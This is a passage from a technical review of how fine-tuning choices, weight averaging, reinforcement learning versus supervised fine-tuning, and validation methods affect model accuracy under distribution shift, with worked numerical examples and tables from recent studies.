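| CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| New subtypes of 17 kinds of animal | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Photographs, clip art and paintings, after training on sketches | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |

Linear probing's average lead over full fine-tuning comes mostly from three of the ten shifts. The move from sketches to other styles and two difficult ImageNet variants account for 60 of the 69 points in its total lead, and its lead on the other seven shifts averages about one point. Full fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set, where the new data closely resemble the old, and it can also do better when the pretrained features are poor.

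Other measurements support the explanation. When Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point for full fine-tuning using the OOD test data, its average OOD accuracy rose only to 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing tuned the same way. Ordinary overfitting late in training is therefore not the main cause of the gap. On the animal images, full fine-tuning changed the features of ID images more than those of OOD images, as the theory predicts, but only about 13% more. When linear probing came first, the features of both changed about a twentieth as much.

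### Mixing old weights with new ones

A developer can also fine-tune in the ordinary way and then go part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, worked with CLIP, which can classify images without any fine-tuning by comparing each image with captions such as "a photo of a dog". If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, their method, WiSE-FT, uses

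$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted versions, which include sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Final layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
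| Final layer, half-and-half mix | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| All layers, half-and-half mix | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The half-and-half mix of all layers was more accurate on both kinds of data than either of the two models it combined. On six other shifts, including satellite images, wildlife cameras and video frames, the same mix was 1.7 to 23.2 percentage points more accurate than the fine-tuned model, and it was at most 0.3 points less accurate on ID data.

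It is surprising that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points gives a model no better than guessing. Fine-tuning appears to keep the weights in a region where every point on the straight line between the old and new weights gives a good model.

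When only the final layer changes, mixing the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. For example, if the original model gives a sketch of a dog a score of 6 for "dog" and 2 for "wolf", and the fine-tuned model gives 3 and 4, the averages are 4.5 and 3, so the mixed model correctly picks "dog". For averaging to help in this way, the better model has to be the more confident one. Wortsman and colleagues found that it usually was. The original model had larger margins between its top two scores on most shifted data, and the fine-tuned model had larger margins on ImageNet.

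Their experiments with ordinary settings show that ID accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on shifted data. Two learning rates gave accuracies 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart on shifted data. Raising the learning rate from a very small value to a moderate one gained 5 points on ImageNet and lost 8 under shift. No learning rate, training length or regularisation method in their comparison, including a penalty on the distance from the original weights, matched the best mixes. The only method that did was another form of weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. Mixing also requires a choice of $\alpha$, but $\alpha=0.5$ was close to the best value in most experiments, which helps a developer who has no target data for tuning.

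### What averaging can remove

Averaging several fine-tuned models is a related idea, and its effect follows from the bias-variance formula. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, fine-tuned one pretrained network many times with different settings and averaged the weights. For $M$ models, they split the expected squared error on the target data into four terms:

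$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

Covariance measures how much the predictions of two of the models deviate from the average prediction in the same direction. The locality term, $\bar\Delta^2$, is the expected squared distance between the averaged weights and those of the model furthest from them. It appears because averaging weights only approximates averaging predictions, and the approximation gets worse as the models' weights move apart.

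The middle terms come from the variance of a mean. Averaging $M$ predictions gives $M$ variance terms and $M(M-1)$ covariance terms, all divided by $M^2$. The models have the same bias on average, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

If the locality term is negligible, averaging 20 models with a squared bias of 0.1, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.2 lowers the error from 1.1 for a single model to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.19 = 0.34. If the squared bias is instead 1, the variance 0.1 and the covariance 0.02, a single model's error is still 1.1, but averaging lowers it only to 1.02.

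Ramé and colleagues connect these two cases to two kinds of shift. For very wide networks, they derived that variance grows under covariate shift, as the target inputs move away from the training inputs and the training data constrain predictions less. Averaging should help in this case. If the relation between input and label changes, every model learns the old relation and makes the same mistakes, so the error is bias.

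Their experiments support this. On DomainBed, a collection of five image datasets that hold out one visual style or location at a time for testing, ordinary fine-tuning after linear probing reached 65.6% accuracy. Averaging the weights of 20 models raised this to 67.6%, and averaging 60 raised it to 68.0%. Developers often train many models anyway to find good settings, and the averaged model takes no more computation to run than a single one.

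The result was very different on Colored MNIST, where the networks trained on digits whose colour usually agreed with the label and were tested on digits where it usually disagreed. A single network scored 10.3% and the average of 20 scored 10.6%, so both were relying on colour. When the researchers used target data to choose models, the single network rose to 21.5% and the average stayed at 10.6%. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a rule that works equally well in every training environment, reached 58.5%.

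For averaging to work, the models also have to differ, but not too much. Averaging weights from separate runs worked better than averaging weights from different points in one run, because models from separate runs shared fewer errors. But when the runs used extreme settings or started with different final layers, the average could be worse than the individual models.

The link between covariate shift and variance is weaker than these results suggest. Yang and colleagues found that bias made up most of the added error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which are also an example of covariate shift. This is consistent with the theory of Ramé and colleagues, which counts errors on inputs that the training distribution never covers as bias. They expect pretraining to reduce this bias. Their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so averaging may work best once pretraining has removed much of the bias.

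Mixing a fine-tuned model with its original can lower bias as well as variance. The two learned from different data, so the original may lack a bias that fine-tuning introduced.

### Is staying close enough?

All these methods keep the model near its pretrained starting point, and many others do so with a penalty during training. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) measured how far several methods moved a CLIP model during fine-tuning on ImageNet, relative to the size of the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning moved it by 0.38 and WiSE-FT by 0.08. The distance correlated at −0.82 with how much of its zero-shot accuracy (accuracy without task-specific training) the model kept, and methods that moved it by more than 0.30 lost over 15% of that accuracy.

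A correlation of that size accounts for about two thirds of the variation. It also doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because three of the four methods that moved furthest trained on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the model. That training could reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to distance.

Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, argue that distance in weights is an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. In the three-weight example, doubling both features and halving the final layer changes every weight but no predictions. Penalties on changes in features or output scores have similar problems, and Yuan and colleagues found that each kind worked for some CLIP designs but not for others.

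They penalise the change in the model's predictions directly. The penalty is the average squared difference between the fine-tuned model $f_\theta$ and the original $f_0$,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big|f_\theta(\tilde x_i)-f_0(\tilde x_i)\big|^2$$

where each $\tilde x_i$ is a randomly altered training image. The alterations are essential, because two models can agree on all the training data and differ elsewhere, as the probed and the fine-tuned versions of the three-weight network do. A further term encourages the model to give an image and its altered copy the same prediction. Across four CLIP designs, the method raised ID accuracy above that of ordinary fine-tuning and OOD accuracy above that of the original model.

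The altered images stand in for the unknown target data, so the penalty protects the model's behaviour only on shifts that resemble the alterations. Yuan and colleagues also consider only shifts that leave the relation between input and label unchanged. If the original model relies on a spurious feature, a penalty for departing from that model would preserve this reliance too.

### Fine-tuning against attacks

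Adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model on adversarial images, makes attacks less effective but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, traced the gain in robustness and the loss of accuracy to different parts of the network. They replaced the layers of an ordinary CLIP model one after another, starting from the input, with those of an adversarially fine-tuned copy.

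Most of the protection came from the beginning of the network. On a set of object photographs, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention module, which controls which parts of the image are combined, raised it to 80.7%. The new first layer had learned to suppress fine detail, where most adversarial noise is found.

Replacing the deeper layers mainly hurt performance. On pictures of flowers, which were not used in the fine-tuning, accuracy fell as more layers came from the adversarial copy, both with and without attacks. Nie and colleagues conclude that the deep layers overfit the fine-tuning set. They then built a defence that freezes all the pretrained weights and changes only how the first stages process the image. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, it was 10.8% better on clean images and 4.4% better under attack than standard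 adversarial fine-tuning, and it needed about 2,000 training images instead of 1.28 million.

The largest comparison of fine-tuning choices, however, seems to favour full fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pretrained networks, two adversarial training objectives, three fine-tuning methods and six small datasets. Testing each combination on clean images, three kinds of attack and common corruptions such as blur and snow gave 7,200 measurements. Full fine-tuning for 50 epochs did best overall, ahead of full fine-tuning for five epochs and linear probing. Networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets did best when there was enough compute, while networks pretrained on adversarial images were clearly best for short or partial fine-tuning.

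Kumar and colleagues' theory can explain the difference. Linear probing does well only if the pretrained features already suit the new inputs. Adversarial noise easily disrupts features from ordinary pretraining, so a final layer trained on a frozen network has few robust features to use. Adversarial pretraining provides them. The study measures robustness to artificial changes to images, which predicts performance under natural shifts only loosely, so its results are a weak guide to fine-tuning a model for a new hospital or country.

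Defences that work against attacks can be quite different from those that work under natural shifts. Chopra and colleagues found that WiSE-FT kept most of CLIP's accuracy on natural shifts but had 0% accuracy under attack. Their own method penalises unstable features and sharp loss surfaces, where small changes in the weights raise the loss a lot. It reached 22.4% accuracy under attack and 57.0% on OOD data, compared with the original model's 57.4% on OOD data.

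### Can pretraining go on for too long?

For language models, fine-tuning usually teaches the model to follow instructions. Longer pretraining gives a better starting point, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that it doesn't always lead to a better fine-tuned model. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each one in the same way.

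Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily with more pretraining. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a version pretrained on half as much text. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

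Longer pretraining can leave a model worse after fine-tuning, and the proposed cause is that it makes the weights more sensitive to any change. This is not overfitting in the usual sense, because the pretrained model itself never got worse. In a test on small models with 15 to 90 million parameters, pretrained on 4 to 128 billion tokens, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage to models with longer pretraining. The benefit of more pretraining at first outweighs this growing damage but later does not, so the error after the weights are changed falls and then rises as pretraining gets longer.

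Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern, and the turning point came after less pretraining when the learning rate was higher. A lower learning rate delays the problem, but the model then learns less of the new task.

These experiments mainly test how well a model adapts. Springer and colleagues use "OOD" for general benchmarks that differ from the instruction data, such as common-sense questions. The pretrained model already did well on many of them, so a lower score after fine-tuning shows that the model lost some of that ability. It is weak evidence of how the final model would handle inputs that neither pretraining nor fine-tuning covered.

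The effect has also appeared only in small models. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters did not show it when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with some 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger models may not have trained long enough to reach the turning point. Springer and colleagues leave open whether this explains the difference.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

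Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce reference answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that handles text and images.

One task is a card game in which the model must combine four card values arithmetically to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the rule test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states the new rule. The other task is to navigate a city by following instructions. The model trains with compass directions and then has to answer with "left" and "right". Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw between training and testing, from black suits to red ones in the card game and from New York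 to other cities in the navigation task.

| Task and change | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new suit colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
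| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The card rows show the share of games solved, and the rows with new directions show the share of correct steps. Both methods started from the same model and used the same amount of compute. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is a clear case of underspecification, because when every training prompt states the same rule, a model that uses the rule and a model that ignores it have the same ID accuracy.

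A model trained with reinforcement learning on the same single rule did not have this problem, but it still failed about 85% of the time on the card game with new values. The benefit of reinforcement learning also depended on letting the model check and revise its answer. Out-of-distribution performance rose by 6.0 points with up to ten attempts, but by only 0.5 points with one attempt.

The amount of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also mattered. Without any supervised fine-tuning, the model gave rambling answers that the checker could not score, and it learned nothing. After too much, reinforcement learning could not restore the lost OOD performance, and the model kept applying the training rule.

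Mixing weights may make that balance easier to achieve. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies WiSE-FT, which mixes fine-tuned weights with pretrained ones, to language models after supervised fine-tuning. Versions of the model from early in fine-tuning give more varied answers, while later ones are more often right on the first attempt. The mixed model can have both qualities. Reinforcement learning reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the mix than from an early or late version. The tests used standard mathematics problems, so they do not measure robustness to a shift in the data.

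*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning because of the learning method itself. The paper studies GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question. GRPO therefore skips the questions that are too hard for the model, while supervised fine-tuning learns from all of them.

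To test whether this filter explains the difference, they sorted training examples by how many of the model's eight answers were right, then fine-tuned on each group separately, using the same number of examples. With a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, training only on hard ImageNet images raised ID accuracy by 7.1 points but lowered accuracy on artistic renditions by 14.1 points. Training on images of medium difficulty raised ID accuracy by 7.3 points and accuracy on artistic renditions by 1.4 points.

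They then compared whole training methods on image classification and on locating objects from a description.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | ImageNet classes (ID) | Average of four shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all examples | 93.7% | 57.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 90.8% | 59.5% |
| Supervised, medium examples only | 92.2% | 60.4% |
| Supervised, easy and medium examples | 91.4% | 62.1% |

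Training without the hard examples, which made up about 13.5% of the ImageNet training data, outperformed reinforcement learning and was three to five times faster. Hard examples also produced much larger weight updates, which would explain how a small share of the data can change the model so much. As in many earlier experiments, the method with the best ID accuracy had the worst OOD accuracy, so ordinary validation would have selected it.

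These results weaken Chu and colleagues' explanation but do not settle the question. Lu and colleagues tested new kinds of images and descriptions, and never changed a rule between training and testing, the kind of change on which supervised fine-tuning had failed most badly. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and most runs trained only a small set of added weights.

Lu and colleagues' advice to discard hard examples also conflicts with Bayat and colleagues' remedy for spurious features, which puts more emphasis on them. The advice probably differs because examples can be hard for different reasons. A photograph of a waterbird on land is hard because the background misleads the model, and it is one of the few images that can train the model to rely on the bird. A blurred or wrongly labelled photograph is hard because it contains little to learn, and a model can fit it only by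 memorising it. A developer cannot tell from difficulty alone which kind of example the model has failed on.

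## How can the balance be set before the deployment data are seen?

Suppose 90% of a company's training data come from group A and 10% from group B. Model X is wrong on 4% of group A and 30% of group B. Model Y, which the company trained with a stronger weight penalty, is wrong on 7% of A and 15% of B. A random validation set has the same 90/10 mix, so the validation error is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6% for X and 7.8% for Y, and the company picks X. If the two groups are equally common in deployment, the error is 17% for X and 11% for Y.

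Y is better whenever group B makes up more than a sixth of the deployment data, so a rough forecast of the new mix would be enough to choose correctly.

### Reweighting the validation data

A company that has such a forecast can correct its validation score with the labels it already has. It weights each validation example by how much more common that kind of example will be in deployment:

$$w(x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

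Here $P_S$ is the training (source) distribution and $P_T$ the target distribution. The weight is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for group A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for group B. The weighted error of X is then 0.9 × 0.56 × 4% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 17%, and that of Y is 11%, so the company now picks Y. This works for any loss $\ell$, because $P_S$ cancels:

$$\sum_x P_S(x)\,\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\,\ell(x)=\sum_x P_T(x)\,\ell(x)$$

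According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026), Sugiyama and colleagues proposed the cross-validation version of this method in 2007.

The cost is a noisier estimate. In a validation set of 1,000 examples, the 100 examples from group B now carry half of the total weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

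$$\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The company's 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of 1,000² / 2,778, or about 360. If group B had made up only 1% of the training data, the effective sample size would have been about 40.

That is still enough to tell X from Y. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their weighted errors is about 3 percentage points. The true difference is 6 points, so the company would pick Y about 98% of the time. It could not reliably tell apart two models whose weighted errors differed by only one point.

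Lawal and colleagues measured the same drop in effective sample size on real engineering data. They were calibrating prediction intervals (ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time) rather than choosing models, but the weights work in the same way. On power plant data, about 600 held-out examples had an effective sample size of 593 without a shift and 172 under a moderate one. On a small yacht hull dataset, it fell from 19 to 7.

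Developers usually have to estimate the weights. Lawal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell training inputs from unlabelled target inputs, and its predicted odds give the ratio. They created the shift themselves in six datasets, so they knew the exact weights and could check the effect of estimating them, which was very small. When the method gave an interval, it contained the true value 94% of the time with exact weights and 95% with estimated ones. It gave no interval slightly more often with exact weights. The shortage of relevant examples limited the method more than the estimation did.

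### When the weights cannot be known

Estimating weights requires a sample of target inputs, or at least a forecast of how common each group will be, and a developer may have neither before deployment.

The method fails under some shifts even with a perfect forecast. If a kind of input never occurs in the training data, $P_S(x)$ is zero and no weight can make up for the missing examples. If the relation between input and label changes, reweighting the inputs cannot correct the old labels. Weights estimated from the model's inputs can also miss the cause of a shift. One of Lawal and colleagues' datasets comes from an air-quality sensor whose readings drift with the seasons, but the model doesn't receive the date, so the weights cannot fully account for the passage of time.

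To see how far tuning on training data carries over to shifted data, Lawal and colleagues compared each method tuned this way with the same method at its default settings. They used seven datasets, with moderate and severe shifts. The moderate shifts changed how often each condition occurred. Most of the severe ones took the model outside its training range, for example to concrete older than any tested specimen or to hotter weather than any on record. The other two were a new kind of engine fault and a sensor's first winter.

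| Test data | Correlation between the gain on validation data and the gain on test data | Share of cases in which tuning beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 0.33 | 59% |
| Moderate shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Severe shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under a severe shift, tuning was no better than a coin toss, and it could make performance much worse. For one method based on Gaussian processes, tuning changed the assumption about how smooth the true function is, which made the method's score 419% worse on ship engine data and 60% better on building heating data. The correlations are based on 280 comparisons from only seven datasets.

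Validation gave no warning of the sensor's failure either. Intervals from a Gaussian process covered at least 93% of held-out hours from before December, but only 69% to 74% of hours from December to March.

### Holding out whole domains

Developers who cannot see the deployment data can imitate a shift with the data they have. The simplest way is to split the data by the unit that will be new in deployment. Lawal and colleagues' jet engine data contain many readings from each engine, so a random split puts readings from the same engine on both sides. One method's 95% intervals covered 96% of readings from new engines when they held out whole engines for calibration, but only 90% when they held out random readings, which were too easy to predict.

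Data from several domains, such as hospitals, cameras or styles of picture, allow three rules for choosing a model:

- Pooled source validation mixes held-out examples from all the source domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all the source domains but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain.
- Target validation uses labelled examples from the target itself.

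In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared these rules in DomainBed, the benchmark that Ramé and colleagues later used. When they applied the same rules to every method, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as most methods designed for new domains. They argued that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

The evidence that leaving out whole domains leads to better choices is weak, even though it seems closer to deployment. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested this method in stages, starting with pictures in four styles and product reviews from four categories. The leave-one-out score combined the average and lowest accuracy on the omitted domains. Compared with pooled validation, it lowered target accuracy by 0.12 points on the pictures, which is within the noise, and by 0.34 points on the reviews, where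 it did worse in nine of ten repetitions.

For the second stage, Zaveri trained 64 configurations of a pretrained image network for every target, varying the learning rate, weight decay, dropout and other settings that control how closely a network fits its data. He used two benchmarks to design a new rule, looking freely at the target results. The rule keeps the 16 configurations with the best pooled validation accuracy, then picks the one for which the average accuracy on omitted domains minus the standard deviation across them is highest. For example, a configuration that scores 80%, 78% and 76% on three omitted domains gets 78 − 1.6 = 76.4. One that scores 90%, 82% and 65% has a higher average but gets 79 − 10.4 = 68.6.

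Zaveri then froze the rule and applied it to two benchmarks that had played no part in its design.

| Benchmark | Targets | Change in accuracy against pooled validation | Wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 4 | +0.444 points | 2 and 2 |
| Interiors of new car models | 10 | −0.251 points | 3 and 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | 14 | +0.097 points | 5 and 9 |

The 95% interval for the overall change runs from −0.685 to +0.960 points, so the rule may help or harm slightly. Changes on individual targets ranged much more widely, from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera to a loss of 4.3 points in one car. The search worked as Zaveri designed it, and all 14 chosen configurations had a better leave-one-out score than the pooled choice. But only five were more accurate on the target, so the score was a poor guide to target accuracy.

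He suggests several reasons. The source domains may not differ from one another in the way they differ from the target. Leaving out a domain also shrinks the training set. With three source domains, each trial model learns from two, and settings that suit two may not suit three. The score is noisy as well. Retraining a configuration with a new random seed typically moved its target accuracy by about 2.3 points on the wildlife cameras and 1.2 points in the cars, far more than the average effect of the rule.

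Pooled validation did fairly well on the two benchmarks Zaveri had used to design the rule, where he had tested all 64 configurations on each target. The best configuration beat the median one by 2.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the target. The configuration with the best pooled validation accuracy was on average 0.9 points short of the best, compared with 2.1 points for the one with the best average accuracy on omitted domains. This may not hold for a severe shift, because the tests covered shifts between photograph collections and styles of picture, using one pretrained network and short training runs.

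### How much does a wrong choice cost?

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, found the same pattern in networks that outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions. They chose every setting using only validation data from the training source, and also recorded results on images from other institutions. In five of six searches, the setting with the best validation score was not the best on at least one test set.

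The losses were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Kutlusan and Li score the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1, and repeating an identical run changed the score by up to 0.013. In one search over four learning rates, the largest loss on any polyp test set was 0.009. Averaged over the three shifted polyp sets, the rate with the best validation score also scored highest, at 0.757 against 0.744 for the next best.

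Their comparison of ways to change the balance is more informative. They trained a network from scratch on 326 polyp images, then changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Overlap, ID images | Overlap, images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | 0.585 |
| A quarter of the parameters | 0.779 | 0.565 |
| Dropout | 0.782 | 0.578 |
| Stronger weight decay | 0.795 | 0.602 |
| Much heavier data augmentation | 0.803 | 0.641 |

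Shrinking the network, the standard remedy for overfitting, made both scores worse. Augmentation helped most on both kinds of images, so ordinary validation would have been enough to select it, but it would not have revealed the benefit of weight decay, which appeared only on the images from elsewhere. Each row comes from a single run, and the weight-decay gain of 0.017 is only just above the noise.

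Validation can also favour extra capacity that makes little difference on new data. Kutlusan and Li adapted a pretrained network to breast ultrasound and varied the rank, a setting that limits how far fine-tuning can change the network. Raising it from 4 to 32 improved the validation score by 0.046, while scores at two other institutions changed by less than 0.005. The extra capacity did no harm here, but a developer could easily have mistaken the validation gain for a general improvement.

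### A small labelled sample from the target

A developer can avoid all of these guesses by labelling target data, but has to decide how many examples to label. In the opening example, if the models' mistakes are unrelated, 100 labelled examples from the 50/50 mix would lead the company to pick Y about 89% of the time. About 270 would separate the models as well as the 1,000 reweighted examples do. The number is below 360 because both models make most of their mistakes on group B, where the weights are largest.

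Most real choices are closer than this. Suppose two models give different answers on 10% of target inputs, and one is a percentage point more accurate. It takes about 4,000 examples for that gap to reach two standard errors. The developer needs to label only the 400 or so on which the models disagree, because the rest don't affect the difference in accuracy. With dozens of candidates, the best score on a small sample will partly reflect luck. A small sample is therefore more useful for choosing between a few very different models, such as one with and one without a strong weight penalty, than for fine-tuning a setting.

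Selection can only find the best of the models that have been trained. Selecting with target data was not enough to fix the poor performance of Ramé and colleagues' networks on Colored MNIST or Kumar and colleagues' full fine-tuning. Target labels often help more in training, for example to refit the final layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabelled target inputs are usually much cheaper than labels, and several methods use them to estimate accuracy on the target data. The simplest averages the model's confidence in its predictions on these inputs. Another uses labelled ID data to set a confidence threshold. If the model is right on 90% of validation examples, the threshold is set so that 90% of them exceed it. If only 78% of the target inputs exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy on the target data is 78%.

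Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) argue in *ALSA* that confidence discards useful information and that one threshold doesn't suit every class. Their method uses the raw scores the network computes before converting them to probabilities. It learns from the validation set which regions of score space contain mostly correct predictions, and treats a prediction far from all of them as a random guess. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points.

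| Target data | Average confidence | Confidence threshold | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Amazon reviews, new mix of subgroups | 3.7 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Waterbirds, new mix of subgroups | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

ALSA was clearly better when the mix of subgroups changed, and the plain threshold was better on corrupted images. Accuracy estimates that are off by several points can still reveal a serious drop, but they are too imprecise to rank good candidates that differ by one point. All of these methods also assume that a given score means the same thing on new data. If a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses, the model can be wrong while remaining as confident as before.

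Disagreement between two models is another signal of error, because at least one of them is wrong wherever their answers differ. If they disagree on 20% of the new inputs, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so their average error is at least 10%. High agreement does not guarantee low error, because both models may make the same mistakes, as two networks that look only at the background of a bird photograph would. Disagreement can therefore reveal variance, but not a bias that the models share. The critic in Rosenfeld and Garg's bound addresses this weakness by searching for a model that disagrees.

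Measuring how different the new inputs look is even less useful. Kutlusan and Li used the features of a pretrained network to calculate the distance between their training images and each test set. The polyp set furthest from the training images was the easiest of the three shifted sets, with an overlap of 0.867.

### Signals from the trained network

If validation data are unreliable, a developer could try to judge a model from the network itself. One popular measure is the curvature of the training loss, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights change. Many researchers have linked flat minima, where the loss rises slowly, to good generalisation.

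Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, tested this on predicting the properties of molecules, the quality of protein variants and the response of cells to drugs. For each repetition of a task, they trained 48 networks with different learning rates, widths, depths and regularisation, and compared the network that each signal selected. The signals included the largest curvature in any direction and a substitute of their own that takes less compute, based on the average squared activity of the network's units.

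They first checked how well validation ranked the networks. The correlation between validation loss and deployment loss was 0.44 to 0.77 on the molecules, even under a shift, but close to zero on both protein tasks. Curvature and its substitute, which takes less compute, should have been most useful on the protein tasks, but they weren't. On one of these tasks, the chosen network's predictions had a rank correlation with the true values of 0.320 when the network was chosen by validation, 0.303 when it was chosen by the substitute and 0.229 when it was chosen by curvature. Picking a network at random would have given 0.312.

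The easily computed signal correlated with the generalisation gap on most tasks, but the gap is only part of the error. Suppose one network has a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.30, and another has a training loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.05. Even a perfect measure of the gap would favour the second network, although its deployment loss is 0.55 and the first network's is 0.40. An underfitted model often has a small gap, so a developer who selects on the gap alone will tend to choose models that underfit.

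The other protein task was an extreme case. In all 20 repetitions, the signal selected a network with lower deployment error than the one validation selected. Typically, 99.8% of the selected network's units were inactive, and it predicted almost the same value for every protein. Its squared error was low compared with the other networks' because hardly any of them could beat a constant guess, but it was useless for finding good variants.

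On the first protein task, the networks that did best in deployment were less constrained than those that validation selected. They were four times as wide, had learning rates about twice as high and used less regularisation. The training data contained only the weaker half of the variants, and deployment required predictions for stronger ones. Even choosing a network by its number of parameters worked better than validation on this task. Among networks of the same design, those in sharper minima had lower deployment error, which is the opposite of the usual expectation. Nagarsekar and colleagues used small networks without pretraining, so large pretrained models may behave differently.

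### Loss or accuracy?

A developer who stops training early also has to choose what to monitor. Loss and accuracy can give different stopping points, because loss depends on confidence as well as on correctness. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse this for perplexity, the exponential of the average loss and a standard score for language models. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$ and always has the same confidence $c$ in its answer, its average loss is

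$$-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model with 80% accuracy and 70% confidence has a loss of 0.53. A model with 85% accuracy and 99% confidence has a loss of 0.70, because each confident mistake adds so much to the loss. At 99% confidence, a model needs about 89% accuracy to match the first model's loss.

To see whether this matters in practice, they trained a transformer to decide whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, lower loss went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, it no longer did. The copy with the highest accuracy on these long strings had one of the worst losses and was one of the most confident. Stopping at the lowest loss on the long strings would have missed this copy, even with labelled target data.

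This evidence comes from a single small model on a task that transformers find hard. The general lesson is to monitor the quantity that matters in deployment. Accuracy is the better criterion if the system acts only on the top answer, and loss is better if people or other software use the probabilities, since a confident mistake then does more damage than a less confident one.

### Does success on one shifted test set predict another?

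Developers often use a public OOD test set as a stand-in for the deployment data. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested whether success on one such set carries over to others. They fine-tuned open language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested it on seven others throughout training.

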